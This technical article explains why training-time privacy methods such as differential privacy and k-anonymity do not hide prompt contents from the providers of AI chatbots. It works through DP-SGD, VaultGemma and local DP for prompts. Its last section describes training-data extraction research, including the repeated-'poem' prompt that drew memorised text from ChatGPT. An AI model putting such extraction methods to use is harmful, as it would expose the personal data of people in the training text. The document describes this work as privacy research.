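# Personal data in AI prompts: why training-time privacy methods do not protect it

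## Two points at which personal data can leak, and who sees it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. People share a good deal of personal information with services built around these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and that data can leak at two points. Text that a company used to build a model can reappear in the finished model's output and reach a stranger. Text that a user sends to the finished model reaches the provider, which is the company that runs it, and anyone who later obtains the text from the provider. Differential privacy can limit leaks from finished models, and k-anonymity, an older method, can make tables of personal records safer to publish, but neither hides a message from the company that receives it.

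### Training and inference

Training is when a developer sets a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its output. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt. The training text comes from the public internet, partner organisations, and OpenAI's own users, trainers and researchers.

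OpenAI adds that its models keep no copies of this text. This is true in that the weights are not a searchable archive, but they can capture particular passages well enough for the model to reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and it is central to *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024).

Inference is running the finished model on an input. The whole input is called the prompt, and it includes the typed words, uploaded files, earlier turns of the conversation, details the service has saved about the user and any documents it fetches. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. None of this changes the weights, so a model that answers a question about epilepsy on Monday retains nothing from it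 on Tuesday, unless the service includes Monday's conversation in a new prompt. Any record of the conversation is stored in the provider's other systems.

### One message, from the keyboard onwards

Suppose someone types "I am 34, I live in Leeds, I have just been diagnosed with epilepsy" into ChatGPT. The message names nobody, but OpenAI can usually identify the sender by name. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026 version), which also covers the United Kingdom, the company collects prompts along with the sender's IP address, browser type and time of request. It also holds the account's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information.

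Anthropic, which makes Claude, encrypts conversations in transit and in storage. That helps against someone who listens on the network or steals a disk, but not against the provider, which has to decrypt the text to answer it. A messaging app with end-to-end encryption can keep messages from the company that runs it because the company only passes scrambled data along and never computes on it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a hosted chatbot can't do this because the hardware that runs the model needs unencrypted access to the request. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) describes the same condition for cloud-hosted models in general, whose users must send their prompts verbatim. Apple's workaround, launched in 2024, is confidential computing, in which the model runs on sealed servers that even their operator is not meant to be able to read. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes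 the extension of that system to Google's data centres. The Leeds message, sent to an ordinary chatbot, doesn't have this protection.

Once decrypted, the text can end up in places other than the model. Apple gives some examples. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, may decrypt traffic and record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot a fault. A software update may add routine logging that captures sensitive text, and outside researchers would have no way to notice. An administrator backing up a failing server may copy user data along with everything else. These are possible failures, not reported incidents, and Apple listed them while launching a rival design.

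Most storage is a normal part of the service, though. ChatGPT keeps a conversation in the user's history. OpenAI states that it monitors content for misuse, shares personal data with vendors such as cloud hosts, and may disclose it to government authorities. On its free and cheapest paid plans, it also uses the current chat to choose advertisements. If the sender in Leeds was logged in to an employer's business account, the employer's administrators could have access to the message too.

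People may also read the prompt. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users that human reviewers, some of them working for outside contractors, read a subset of chats, and asks them not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. Turning off the setting that lets Google use chats to improve its products reduces this review, but reviewers may still look at chats for safety and security. By default, Anthropic employees cannot open a conversation unless the user has shared it as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. For users who let Anthropic improve its models with their chats, Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company will detach conversations from the user's ID before any review. Google likewise disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to contractors. This removes the email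 address but not the age, city and diagnosis in the sentence itself, although Anthropic also describes tools for filtering or obscuring sensitive details.

Finally, the message may be used in another round of training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from its services for individuals unless the user opts out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. It does not train on business customers' data by default. It also takes steps to reduce the personal information in training data before using it. If the message still gets through intact, the person in Leeds faces a second risk, that a later model will repeat it to a stranger. The chance is probably small for a single sentence, but before training only the company and those it dealt with had the text.

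### Two threat models

A threat model specifies whose data is at risk, who might see it, when, and how. The Leeds message falls under one threat model as a prompt and under another as training data. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by adversary, since any user of a model might try to extract training data, whereas the threat to a prompt comes mainly from the model's owner. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) distinguish them by which data is targeted. They say prompt privacy concerns the user's query and whatever goes with it, and the adversary may be in the communication channel or at the third party that runs the model. They treat extraction of training data as a different subject, even when it happens at inference time.

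A stranger can extract memorised text from a model by sending it prompts. The leak then happens at inference time, but the leaked data entered the model during training.

| | Leak of training data | Exposure of a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Anyone whose details appear in the training text, including people who have never used the service | The user, and anyone the user writes about or uploads files about |
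| Who can see it | Anyone able to query the finished model | The provider and its contractors, then whoever gets the text from them |
| When | Any time after release, for as long as someone runs the model | From the moment of sending, for as long as a copy exists |
| By what means | Queries that draw out memorised text | Ordinary delivery: the text arrives readable |
| Is an attack needed? | Usually, though a model can also repeat memorised text by accident | Not for the provider; an outsider needs a breach, a legal order or the provider's cooperation |
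| What deletion can achieve | Deleting the source text leaves the weights as they are; undoing its effect may take retraining | It removes the provider's stored copy, with exceptions; it cannot recall copies already passed on |

The most important difference for what follows is whether a leak requires an attack. Security researchers usually describe the provider as honest-but-curious. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) defines *honest* as running the model faithfully, since customers would leave if they caught the provider tampering. *Curious* means that the provider may analyse prompts and responses to work out sensitive facts about the sender. The label is a working assumption, and a fairly mild one, since providers' own policies openly describe storing and analysing what users write for stated purposes such as safety and product improvement. Because the provider can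 learn about the epilepsy without an attack, protection against the provider has to start before the text arrives or govern the machine that receives it.

Deletion is also less complete than it seems in both cases. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read even after the user deletes them. OpenAI makes exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for content it has already de-identified and separated from the account, if the user allowed it to use that content to improve its models. Removing one person's record from a trained model is technically difficult and may require retraining the model from scratch, as Miranda and colleagues explain.

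Some leaks don't fit the table well. A company may put confidential examples in its chatbot's prompt, such as a few real medical records that show the model what a good summary looks like. Miranda and colleagues review attacks in which another user of the chatbot extracts the records. The data is in a prompt, but the person who sees it is a stranger asking questions, as in a training-data leak. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five kinds of incident, including leaks through AI agents that act on a user's behalf and the use of models to infer a person's traits from harmless-looking text. Their scheme keeps the same basic division, though. The model acts as a data store when it repeats training text, and is "not directly involved" when a provider's stored chats get out.

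### k-anonymity: a method for releasing tables

Both of the best-known formal privacy methods began with an organisation that already held people's records and wanted to publish something based on them. For k-anonymity, this was a table. In the 1990s the body that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers a copy of its patient data, covering about 135,000 employees and family members, and sold another copy to industry. It believed the data was anonymous. In *k-Anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and comparing it with the patient data. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only he lived in his postal district, so his medical records could be identified.

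Traits such as birth date, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers, meaning that they can identify a person in combination even though each one alone usually does not. Using 1990 census data, Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the American postcode) were probably enough to single out 87% of the United States population. In an earlier paper, *Protecting Privacy when Disclosing Information*, Samarati and Sweeney reported that 12% of the 54,805 people on one voter list had a unique birth date, and 97% had a unique combination of birth date and full postal code.

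A table has k-anonymity if every combination of quasi-identifiers that occurs in it occurs in at least k rows. The publisher gets there by blurring values or removing them. Here are seven of the eleven rows in Sweeney's own illustration, with the last digit of the ZIP code masked and the birth date cut to a year:

| Race | Born | Sex | ZIP | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | short breath |
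| Black | 1965 | m | 0214* | chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | f | 0213* | hypertension |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | obesity |
| White | 1964 | m | 0213* | short breath |

The first four columns are the quasi-identifiers. The smallest group has two rows, so k is 2. Someone who knows that a neighbour is a white man born in 1964 can narrow him down to three rows and no further. The two women born in 1965 are less protected because both have hypertension. A reader who knows that a particular woman is in that group learns her illness without learning which row is hers.

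Developers rarely apply k-anonymity to the text on which they train language models. The method requires data in columns, and someone must decide which columns are quasi-identifiers. Free text has no columns, and almost any remark can help to identify its author. Miranda and colleagues call the method much less effective on unstructured text for this reason. From the few developers who publish their procedures, they conclude that personal details are usually removed at scale with regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text shaped like an email address or a phone number. The developers of OLMo, an openly documented model, considered a more elaborate detection tool but chose regular expressions because the dataset was so large. OpenAI says it excludes sites that aggregate personal data, deletes duplicates and masks personal details with its own tool. These steps are useful,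 but they do not guarantee that each person in the text resembles k-1 others.

### Differential privacy: a method for publishing statistics

Differential privacy came out of a related problem, how a hospital or census office can publish totals and averages without exposing the people behind them. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) traces it to a goal that the statistician Tore Dalenius set in 1977: nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. In 2006 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that any useful release must violate this condition for somebody, given the right background knowledge. For example, if published figures show that 99 of every 100 people in a district smoke, readers will guess that Alice, who lives there, smokes, even if she never took part. Dwork proposed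 a weaker guarantee, that the result should be nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data.

In its now common form the promise is an inequality:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

*M* is the procedure that turns data into a published result, and it must include some randomness. *D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ in one record, such as a hospital's files with and without the patient from Leeds. *S* is any set of possible results, such as "a figure above 400". Pr is the probability, over the random choices in *M*, that the result is in *S*. The inequality must hold for every such pair, in both directions, and for every *S*.

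Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0 they would be equal, and the output would reveal nothing about the data. At ε = 0.1 one may exceed the other by about 10%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 8 by a factor of almost 3,000. Delta (δ) is an allowance for the guarantee to fail, ideally close to zero. Dwork's original definition did not include it.

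Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have epilepsy, and the count is 412 with the Leeds patient and 411 without. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the standard method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero, with a spread of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the spread is 2, so the published figure will typically be off by a couple of patients. Any given figure is at most 1.65 times (e to the power 0.5) as likely to be published with the patient in the files as without. The total is still useful to a medical researcher, but it reveals very little about whether this patient is included.

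The same definition fits the training of a model if the records are training examples and the published result is the set of finished weights. A new prompt is not one of those records, so the guarantee does not cover it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model. The researchers trained it further on 8,000 passages under differential privacy, with ε at 2, 4 and 8. They then ran 1,500 new passages through the model and tried to match the numbers it computed midway through processing to the passages that produced them. Every match was correct at every ε. Matching among known candidates is easier than reconstructing unknown text, but a provider that receives the prompt in readable form needs to do neither.

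## What differential privacy and k-anonymity guarantee, and why a prompt falls outside

A developer who trains a model under differential privacy (DP) has to limit how far any one example can move the weights. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed at Google and described in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

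In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the change in the model's error on that example if the weight increased slightly. The program averages the gradients over the batch and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Most examples have gradients that point in similar directions. An unusual example, such as the only page in the data about a particular person's epilepsy, can have a large gradient that points in a different direction, and an attacker can later look for its effect on the model.

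DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of about *B* examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Treat each gradient as an arrow and shrink any arrow longer than a fixed length *C* until its length is *C*. This step is called clipping.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise from a bell curve whose spread is σ times *C*, and divide by *B*.
5. Move the weights one step against the result.
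6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, η for the size of the step and *g* for the gradient of example *i*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

With *C* = 1, σ = 4 and a batch of 1,000, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to length 1, so its example can shift the average by at most 0.001. The noise typically shifts each number in the average by about 0.004, enough to blur the difference between a batch with that example and one without it.

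Every step uses the training data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Watson sets out the simplest accounting, in which a procedure with ε₁ followed by one with ε₂ has a total loss of ε₁ + ε₂. Abadi and colleagues proved a much smaller total by tracking the noise more closely. For a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 4, batches of 1% of the data and δ = 0.00001, their method gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gives 9.34 for the same run. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 1.26 means that one example can make a result at most 3.5 times as likely, and an ε of 9.34 would allow a factor of about 11,000.

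Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, entirely with DP-SGD. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data was the same 13-trillion-token mixture used for Gemma 2. Each of the 100,000 steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The batches were so large because the noise added at each step is the same size regardless of batch size, so it is smaller relative to the signal from a larger batch. The trained weights satisfy differential privacy with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

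Training a model with differential privacy (DP) makes it less capable. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11%, while Gemma 3, a newer model of the same size trained without DP, scored 40%. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

### What the guarantee covers

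The guarantee applies to the model's weights and holds against a strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues assumed one who has the weights, knows the training procedure and may control every training example except the one being protected. The guarantee also covers anything later computed from the weights, a property called post-processing. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains that this property lets DP-SGD make the gradients private and then apply them to the model as usual.

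The proof is short. Let *f* be any calculation on the weights and *S* any set of results. Let *T* be the set of all weights for which *f* gives a result in *S*. Then

$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in T] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in S] + \delta$$

A chatbot's answer is a calculation of this kind, with two inputs, the weights and the prompt. For any fixed prompt, the proof applies, so the answer depends very little on whether the Leeds message was among the training records. The proof does not limit how much the answer may change when the weights stay fixed and the prompt changes from "I have epilepsy" to "I have asthma". A medical answer has to change in that case to be useful.

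The provider doesn't need the answer because it has the prompt. Let *S* be the event that the provider's log reads "I have epilepsy". The probability of *S* is 1 if the sender typed those words and 0 if the sender typed "I have asthma". The definition of differential privacy then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ must be 1 whatever the value of ε. Because δ is the allowance for failure, a δ of 1 guarantees nothing. A smaller δ would require adding randomness to the prompt before the provider logs it, but DP-SGD adds its randomness to the gradients during training, before the conversation begins.

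*Ted is writing things*, a blog about differential privacy, derives the rule for ε with no δ: seeing the output can multiply the odds of one dataset against another by at most e^ε. Suppose a stranger thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer trained a model on the Leeds message. With ε = 2, the odds can rise from 1:99 to at most 7.39:99, a probability of 6.9%. This limit holds however many questions the stranger asks the model and whatever else the stranger already knows. A stranger who started at 50% could reach 88%, so ε = 2 still allows a lot of learning when the suspicion is already strong.

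Whatever the provider believed beforehand, receiving the message as a prompt makes it nearly certain of the information in it, and the only remaining doubt is whether the sender told the truth.

Even in training, differential privacy does not hide data from the company that does the training. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that the usual form, global DP, requires a trusted curator, or data holder, "who knows the dataset in the clear". Miranda and colleagues quote a textbook description by Dwork and Roth of differential privacy as a promise that the curator makes to the people in the data. NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, also describes the technique in terms of people whose information appears in a dataset.

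In DP-SGD, the developer is the curator, and its training program must read each example to compute a gradient. If a provider trained its next model on the Leeds message with DP-SGD, the sender would be well protected from a stranger who used that model, but the provider would still hold the message in its logs and training files.

### One record, or several

Everything above assumes that the fact appears in a single record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. Researchers call this choice the unit of privacy. For VaultGemma it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or only part of a long one.

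If a fact appears in *n* records, the guarantee for the fact weakens from ε to *n*ε, because removing the fact means changing all *n* records, one after another. The factor e^ε applies each time. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, and leaving out δ, which also grows, a stranger's 1% belief that the training data contained the fact can rise this far:

| Sequences that contain the fact | Bound on ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
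|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 99.99% |

The last row is there because VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times (fewer than three for most sources), and their guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. Sinha and McKenna write that the model essentially does not know a fact if information relating to it occurs in only one sequence, but will in general be able to provide it if many sequences contain it. The table's figures are upper limits, and real leakage is often well below them. However, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi got VaultGemma to complete some passages that recur in a public dataset.

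User-level privacy uses a larger unit, everything one person contributed. Sinha and McKenna say it would be the better choice when a developer can tell whose data is whose, but with web text the developer usually can't.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that even user-level differential privacy falls short for language, because people write about each other. If Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie, removing everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in Bob's messages. Some of the people at risk may have contributed no data. To match what people mean by a secret, the protected unit would have to be the secret itself, wherever it appears, but no one has a general way to mark where a secret begins and ends in text. The paper still recommends DP training over the same training without it, but objects to telling users that their secrets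 are safe.

### Why a message has no crowd

k-anonymity also starts from a holder with the complete data. Blurring would have made William Weld harder to find in the copies that the Massachusetts insurance body handed out, but the body itself would have kept the original table. A person who sends a prompt is in the opposite position, since the company is the one receiving the data.

Suppose the provider applied *k*-anonymity to its own logs. Each row carries an account name or number that belongs to one customer, so *k* is 1. Removing the account leaves free text, which has no fixed quasi-identifiers to generalize, and each detail in the text reduces the number of people it could describe. If each detail applied to half of all people, independently of the others, twenty details would together apply to about one person in a million. Real details are rarely independent, which slows the narrowing,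 but many apply to far fewer than half of all people. A long conversation about a job, a family and an illness will soon contain enough details to identify one person.

Removing the obvious identifiers from a prompt does not reliably protect the people it describes. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* gives the example of someone who writes a social security number partly in words ("the first 2 digits are two two"), which a pattern search for digits misses. In another of its examples, a mention of Alice's custody battle reveals a divorce without stating it. The paper compares free text to a table with an enormous number of columns. Researchers have repeatedly failed to anonymise such tables by deleting attributes, either leaving enough to identify people or deleting so much that the data is of little use.

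Being indistinguishable from others may not protect a person if the whole group shares the sensitive fact, like the two women with hypertension in Sweeney's table. Prompts can easily produce groups like that. If a clinic runs a chatbot for people with epilepsy and removes every name from the logs, fifty users may look exactly alike, but anyone reading the logs can still tell that all fifty wrote to an epilepsy service.

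### Examples inside a prompt

The definition of differential privacy is not limited to training. A record can be a training example, a row in a table or a sentence that someone is about to send. Protecting a prompt this way requires deciding where to add the noise, which determines who can still see the original text.

A prompt still has a curator when an organization fills it with other people's records and lets users query the chatbot. A hospital, for example, may put forty patient records into its chatbot's prompt as examples of how to sort new cases, a practice known as in-context learning. Staff and patients then ask the chatbot questions. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) was, by its own account, the first study of the privacy of data that developers use in this way.

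Watson lists a general technique called sample-and-aggregate that suits this case. The hospital divides the forty records into ten groups of four and puts each group in a separate prompt. It sends each prompt with the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a new case is urgent, and counts the votes. Each patient's record is in only one group, so it can change the count by at most one. The hospital adds Laplace noise to the count, as in the epilepsy total earlier, and publishes only the majority answer. With nine votes for yes and ε = 1, the noise would overturn the result less than 1% of the time. This gives the patients in the examples a guarantee against whoever asks the question, although each further question adds to the total ε.

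The forty patients have no such guarantee against the provider, which received all ten prompts and therefore all their records in plain text. The hospital can improve on this by doing the private computation on its own machines. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes DP-OPT, which uses a local model to write a better prompt and combines results under differential privacy. In this setup, the hospital is the curator and the finished prompt is the published result, so the guarantee holds against the provider for those forty patients. If a doctor then types a new patient's details into the chatbot, the provider still receives them in plain text.

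### Noise that the sender adds

To protect the new details, the sender has to add the noise before sending. This is local differential privacy. The inequality is the same, but the two neighbouring datasets become two messages that one person might have sent, *x* and *x′*, and every possible received text *y* must be nearly as likely from one as from the other:

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

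*Lowering the cost of anonymization* introduces differential privacy with randomised response, a simple version used in surveys. Each participant in a survey about illness answers at random with probability 50% and truthfully otherwise. If the random answers are half yes and half no, a person with epilepsy says yes 75% of the time and a person without it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If people answer at random 75% of the time, ε falls to about 0.5, and if they do so 25% of the time, it rises to about 1.9. No single answer proves much, but the researcher can use the known probabilities to estimate the total accurately.

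This works because the researcher wants a total, and the errors largely cancel over thousands of people. They would not cancel for the person in Leeds, who wants advice about a single case.

The numbers are bad for words in particular. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 words and require that every word could plausibly have come from any other. The natural extension of randomised response sends the true word with probability

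$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 49{,}999}$$

and otherwise sends one of the other words at random. No method that meets the definition for the full vocabulary does better on average. If some word gets through intact with probability *p*, every other word must turn into it with probability at least *p*/e^ε. Those probabilities take up room that the other words need for getting through intact themselves, and adding up over the whole vocabulary gives the formula as the limit. For a message of 100 words, with the costs of the words added together:

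| ε for each word | Chance that a word survives | Expected survivors out of 100 | ε for the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 31% | 31 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 98% | 98 | 1,500 |

At ε = 1 per word, the provider and the model both receive nonsense. At ε = 10, about a third of the words survive, which is probably too few for good advice. The message's total ε of 1,000 also lets the odds on what the sender wrote change by a factor with 435 digits, which is no practical limit. If the sender sets ε = 1 for the whole message, each word gets 0.01 and is only 1% more likely to survive than if the software had picked words at random.

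The usual remedy is to shrink the set of words that must look alike. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes systems that add noise to the numbers representing each word and then pick a nearby word, and others that replace only the sensitive words, each from a short list of similar ones. Far more words then stay unchanged, about half of them at ε = 3 with a list of 20. But the guarantee now covers only the choice within the list, and the provider can see which list it was. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about a medicine. The software replaces its name with that of a similar drug, so the provider can't be sure which one the person takes but can still make a good guess at the illness. This is the same problem as in Sweeney's hypertension example, even though this method has a formal guarantee.

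Ganesh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the unit of privacy. Protecting a whole conversation as one unit requires so much noise that the answer is useless, but when each word is protected separately, the private information can usually be inferred from the rest of the text. None of the eleven publicly available tools for protecting prompts that they examined used differential privacy, although much of the research does. They attribute this to accessibility, since users can easily understand a tool that blanks out names.

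A large ε guarantees no meaningful protection, so any evidence that such a system protects privacy has to come from trying to attack it. The provider still may not be able to read a particular message, because the bound describes the worst case.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The conflict behind these numbers is that the provider and the model receive the same text, so the provider can learn about the sender from anything the model can use to help them. Zhang and colleagues tried to turn this into a theorem. In their setting, a client alters a prompt at random and sends it to a model it can reach only through the provider's interface. The honest-but-curious provider tries to recover the original words.

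They compare three probability distributions over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text for a model. *P* is the distribution for the original prompt, *P̃* for the altered prompt, and *Q* for a prompt that has nothing to do with the client. Leakage, *L*, is how much closer the provider gets to the original words when it sees the altered prompt than when it sees an unrelated one. Utility loss, *U*, is how much worse the model does with the altered prompt than with the original. The theorem is

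$$\frac{b}{a}\,L + U \;\ge\; b \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the task and the attacker.

The proof starts from two bounds. Leakage, *L*, is at least *a* times the distance from the altered prompt to an unrelated one, and utility loss, *U*, is at least *b* times the distance from the original prompt to the altered one. By the triangle inequality, these two distances add up to at least the distance from the original prompt to the unrelated one. If *a* and *b* were both 0.5 and that direct distance were 0.9, *L* + *U* would be at least 0.45, so a client who wanted leakage of 0.1 would have to accept a utility loss of at least 0.35.

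The form of this result is reasonable, but a lot depends on its assumptions. The assumption about usefulness requires *b* to be above zero, which in effect means that altering the prompt usually makes the answer worse. Removing "epilepsy" from a question about epilepsy would do so, but removing "Leeds" would not if the answer doesn't depend on where the sender lives. If a client removes only details like "Leeds", the answer is just as useful, so *b* is zero and the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0.

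Zhang and colleagues make an odder assumption about the attacker, that the provider improves its guess over many rounds, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They support this with AdaGrad and Adam, two standard algorithms for following gradients. The wording resembles that of an earlier theorem on federated learning, in which many parties train a model together and exchange gradients that an attacker can use, but a provider that receives an altered sentence has only that sentence. The assumption is also close to what the theorem should establish, because the error is the distance to the original prompt, and an average error that shrinks towards zero means that the attacker ends up with the original.

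A further condition, on how much more an altered prompt reveals, is flawed as printed because it compares altered prompts with a set that includes them, so an altered prompt would have to reveal more than itself. The proof seems to need a comparison with unrelated prompts. Even then, the condition covers every pair of altered and unrelated prompts, and noise strong enough for local differential privacy can turn any prompt into any other. The two sets therefore overlap, and the condition fails for prompts in both sets unless the provider recovers nothing from them.

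The measure of leakage is also narrow, because it measures only how close the provider gets to the original words and treats all of them as equally private. A paraphrase that kept the diagnosis but changed most of the wording might score well.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem doesn't settle these points. Zhang and colleagues took 50-token passages from news stories and altered them with InferDPT, a word-replacement system, at 24 levels of noise. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote a continuation of each altered passage, and a small local model with access to the original passage repaired the continuation. GPT-3.5 also played the attacker and tried to restore the original words. Utility loss fell as leakage rose, as the theorem predicts. But the plotted leakage runs only from about zero to 0.006, the attacker was a prompted general chatbot rather than a purpose-built method,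 and the experiment did not estimate *a* or *b*. The result supports a trade-off for that system on that task, but doesn't show how large the minimum utility loss is for other systems or tasks.

So the theorem is best read as a formal sketch of why adding random noise to the parts of a prompt that the answer needs makes the answer less useful. It doesn't cover several other options, such as deleting what the answer doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues also leave out encryption and computation split between several parties, because a client that can only send text to someone else's interface can't use them.

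Another approach is to use more computation. *Ask in the Crowd* proposes that the client's software write several dummy questions, shuffle the real one among them and send them all. The software doesn't alter the real question, and the answers to it are nearly as good as without protection. If there are nine dummies and all ten questions look equally likely to be real, the provider has at best a 10% chance of guessing the right one. This hides the real question in a group, somewhat as k-anonymity hides a person's record, and it has similar weaknesses. The dummies have to be believable for that sender and consistent over time. If someone asks about epilepsy every week and the dummy topics change each time, epilepsy stands out.

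The remaining option is to keep the prompt on the user's device. Abadi and colleagues noted in 2016 that a model stored on a phone can answer without sending the user's data to a central server. Such models were part of the reason for their interest in DP-SGD, because a phone's owner can inspect the weights. Differential privacy then protects the people in the training data from the phone's owner, while the owner's prompts are private because they stay on the phone.

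## Experiments on leaks from training data

Developers train with DP to stop outsiders from using the finished model to learn about people in its training data. Researchers imitate these outsiders with two kinds of attack. In an extraction attack, they try to make the model output text from its training data. In a membership attack, they already have a text, such as a patient's record, and try to work out whether the developer trained on it.

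### Extraction

A text is usually called extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable output (Neel and Chang, 2023, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*). For example, if the words "Their email address is" lead a model to write one person's address, that address is extractable. Neel and Chang trace the research to a 2019 experiment in which Carlini and colleagues planted unusual sequences, called canaries, in a language model's training data and recovered them from the trained model. Carlini and others later extracted 600 memorised examples from GPT-2 without planting anything. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2's output included personal details of real people.

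ChatGPT was harder to attack because OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, not to continue whatever text it received. Researchers got round this by telling it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) recounts that it switched to other text after several hundred repetitions. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) credits Nasr and colleagues (2023) with using repetitive prompts like this to obtain word-for-word training data from early versions of ChatGPT. The researchers needed only ordinary user access.

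To measure memorisation in bulk, researchers usually take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50, and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. A match doesn't always mean memorisation, though. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that use very short sequences or prompts that already contain the answer. ChatGPT will repeat a *Star Trek* quotation on request, but it will also repeat a paragraph that someone has just written, so a researcher who tried this only on training data would record a high success rate. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having stored that sequence. They would call a text memorised only if the model predicts it better than a model trained on the same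 data without that text, and many reported cases fail that test. For personal data, the objection applies more to an email address made from a first name and a surname, which is easy to guess, than to a phone number.

### Hubble

Researchers can best meet this objection by controlling what goes into the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained each model twice, once on the plain text and once with extra texts inserted at random places. The extra texts included chat logs labelled with usernames and biographies built from a template, with details such as birthplace, university, birth date, email address and an ID code. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and the texts inserted 0 times served as controls.

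The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows part of a biography and wants the rest. When the attacker knew most of the other details, the attack on the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens succeeded close to 100% of the time if the training data contained 16 copies of the biography. It succeeded much less often when the attacker knew only the name. Memorisation grew more slowly with the number of copies when the same texts were spread through 500 billion tokens, but larger models memorised texts after fewer copies.

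Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation depended on when the texts appeared in training. The final model did not retain texts inserted only in the first quarter of training. It memorised more when they inserted the texts only in the last quarter than when they spread the copies throughout.

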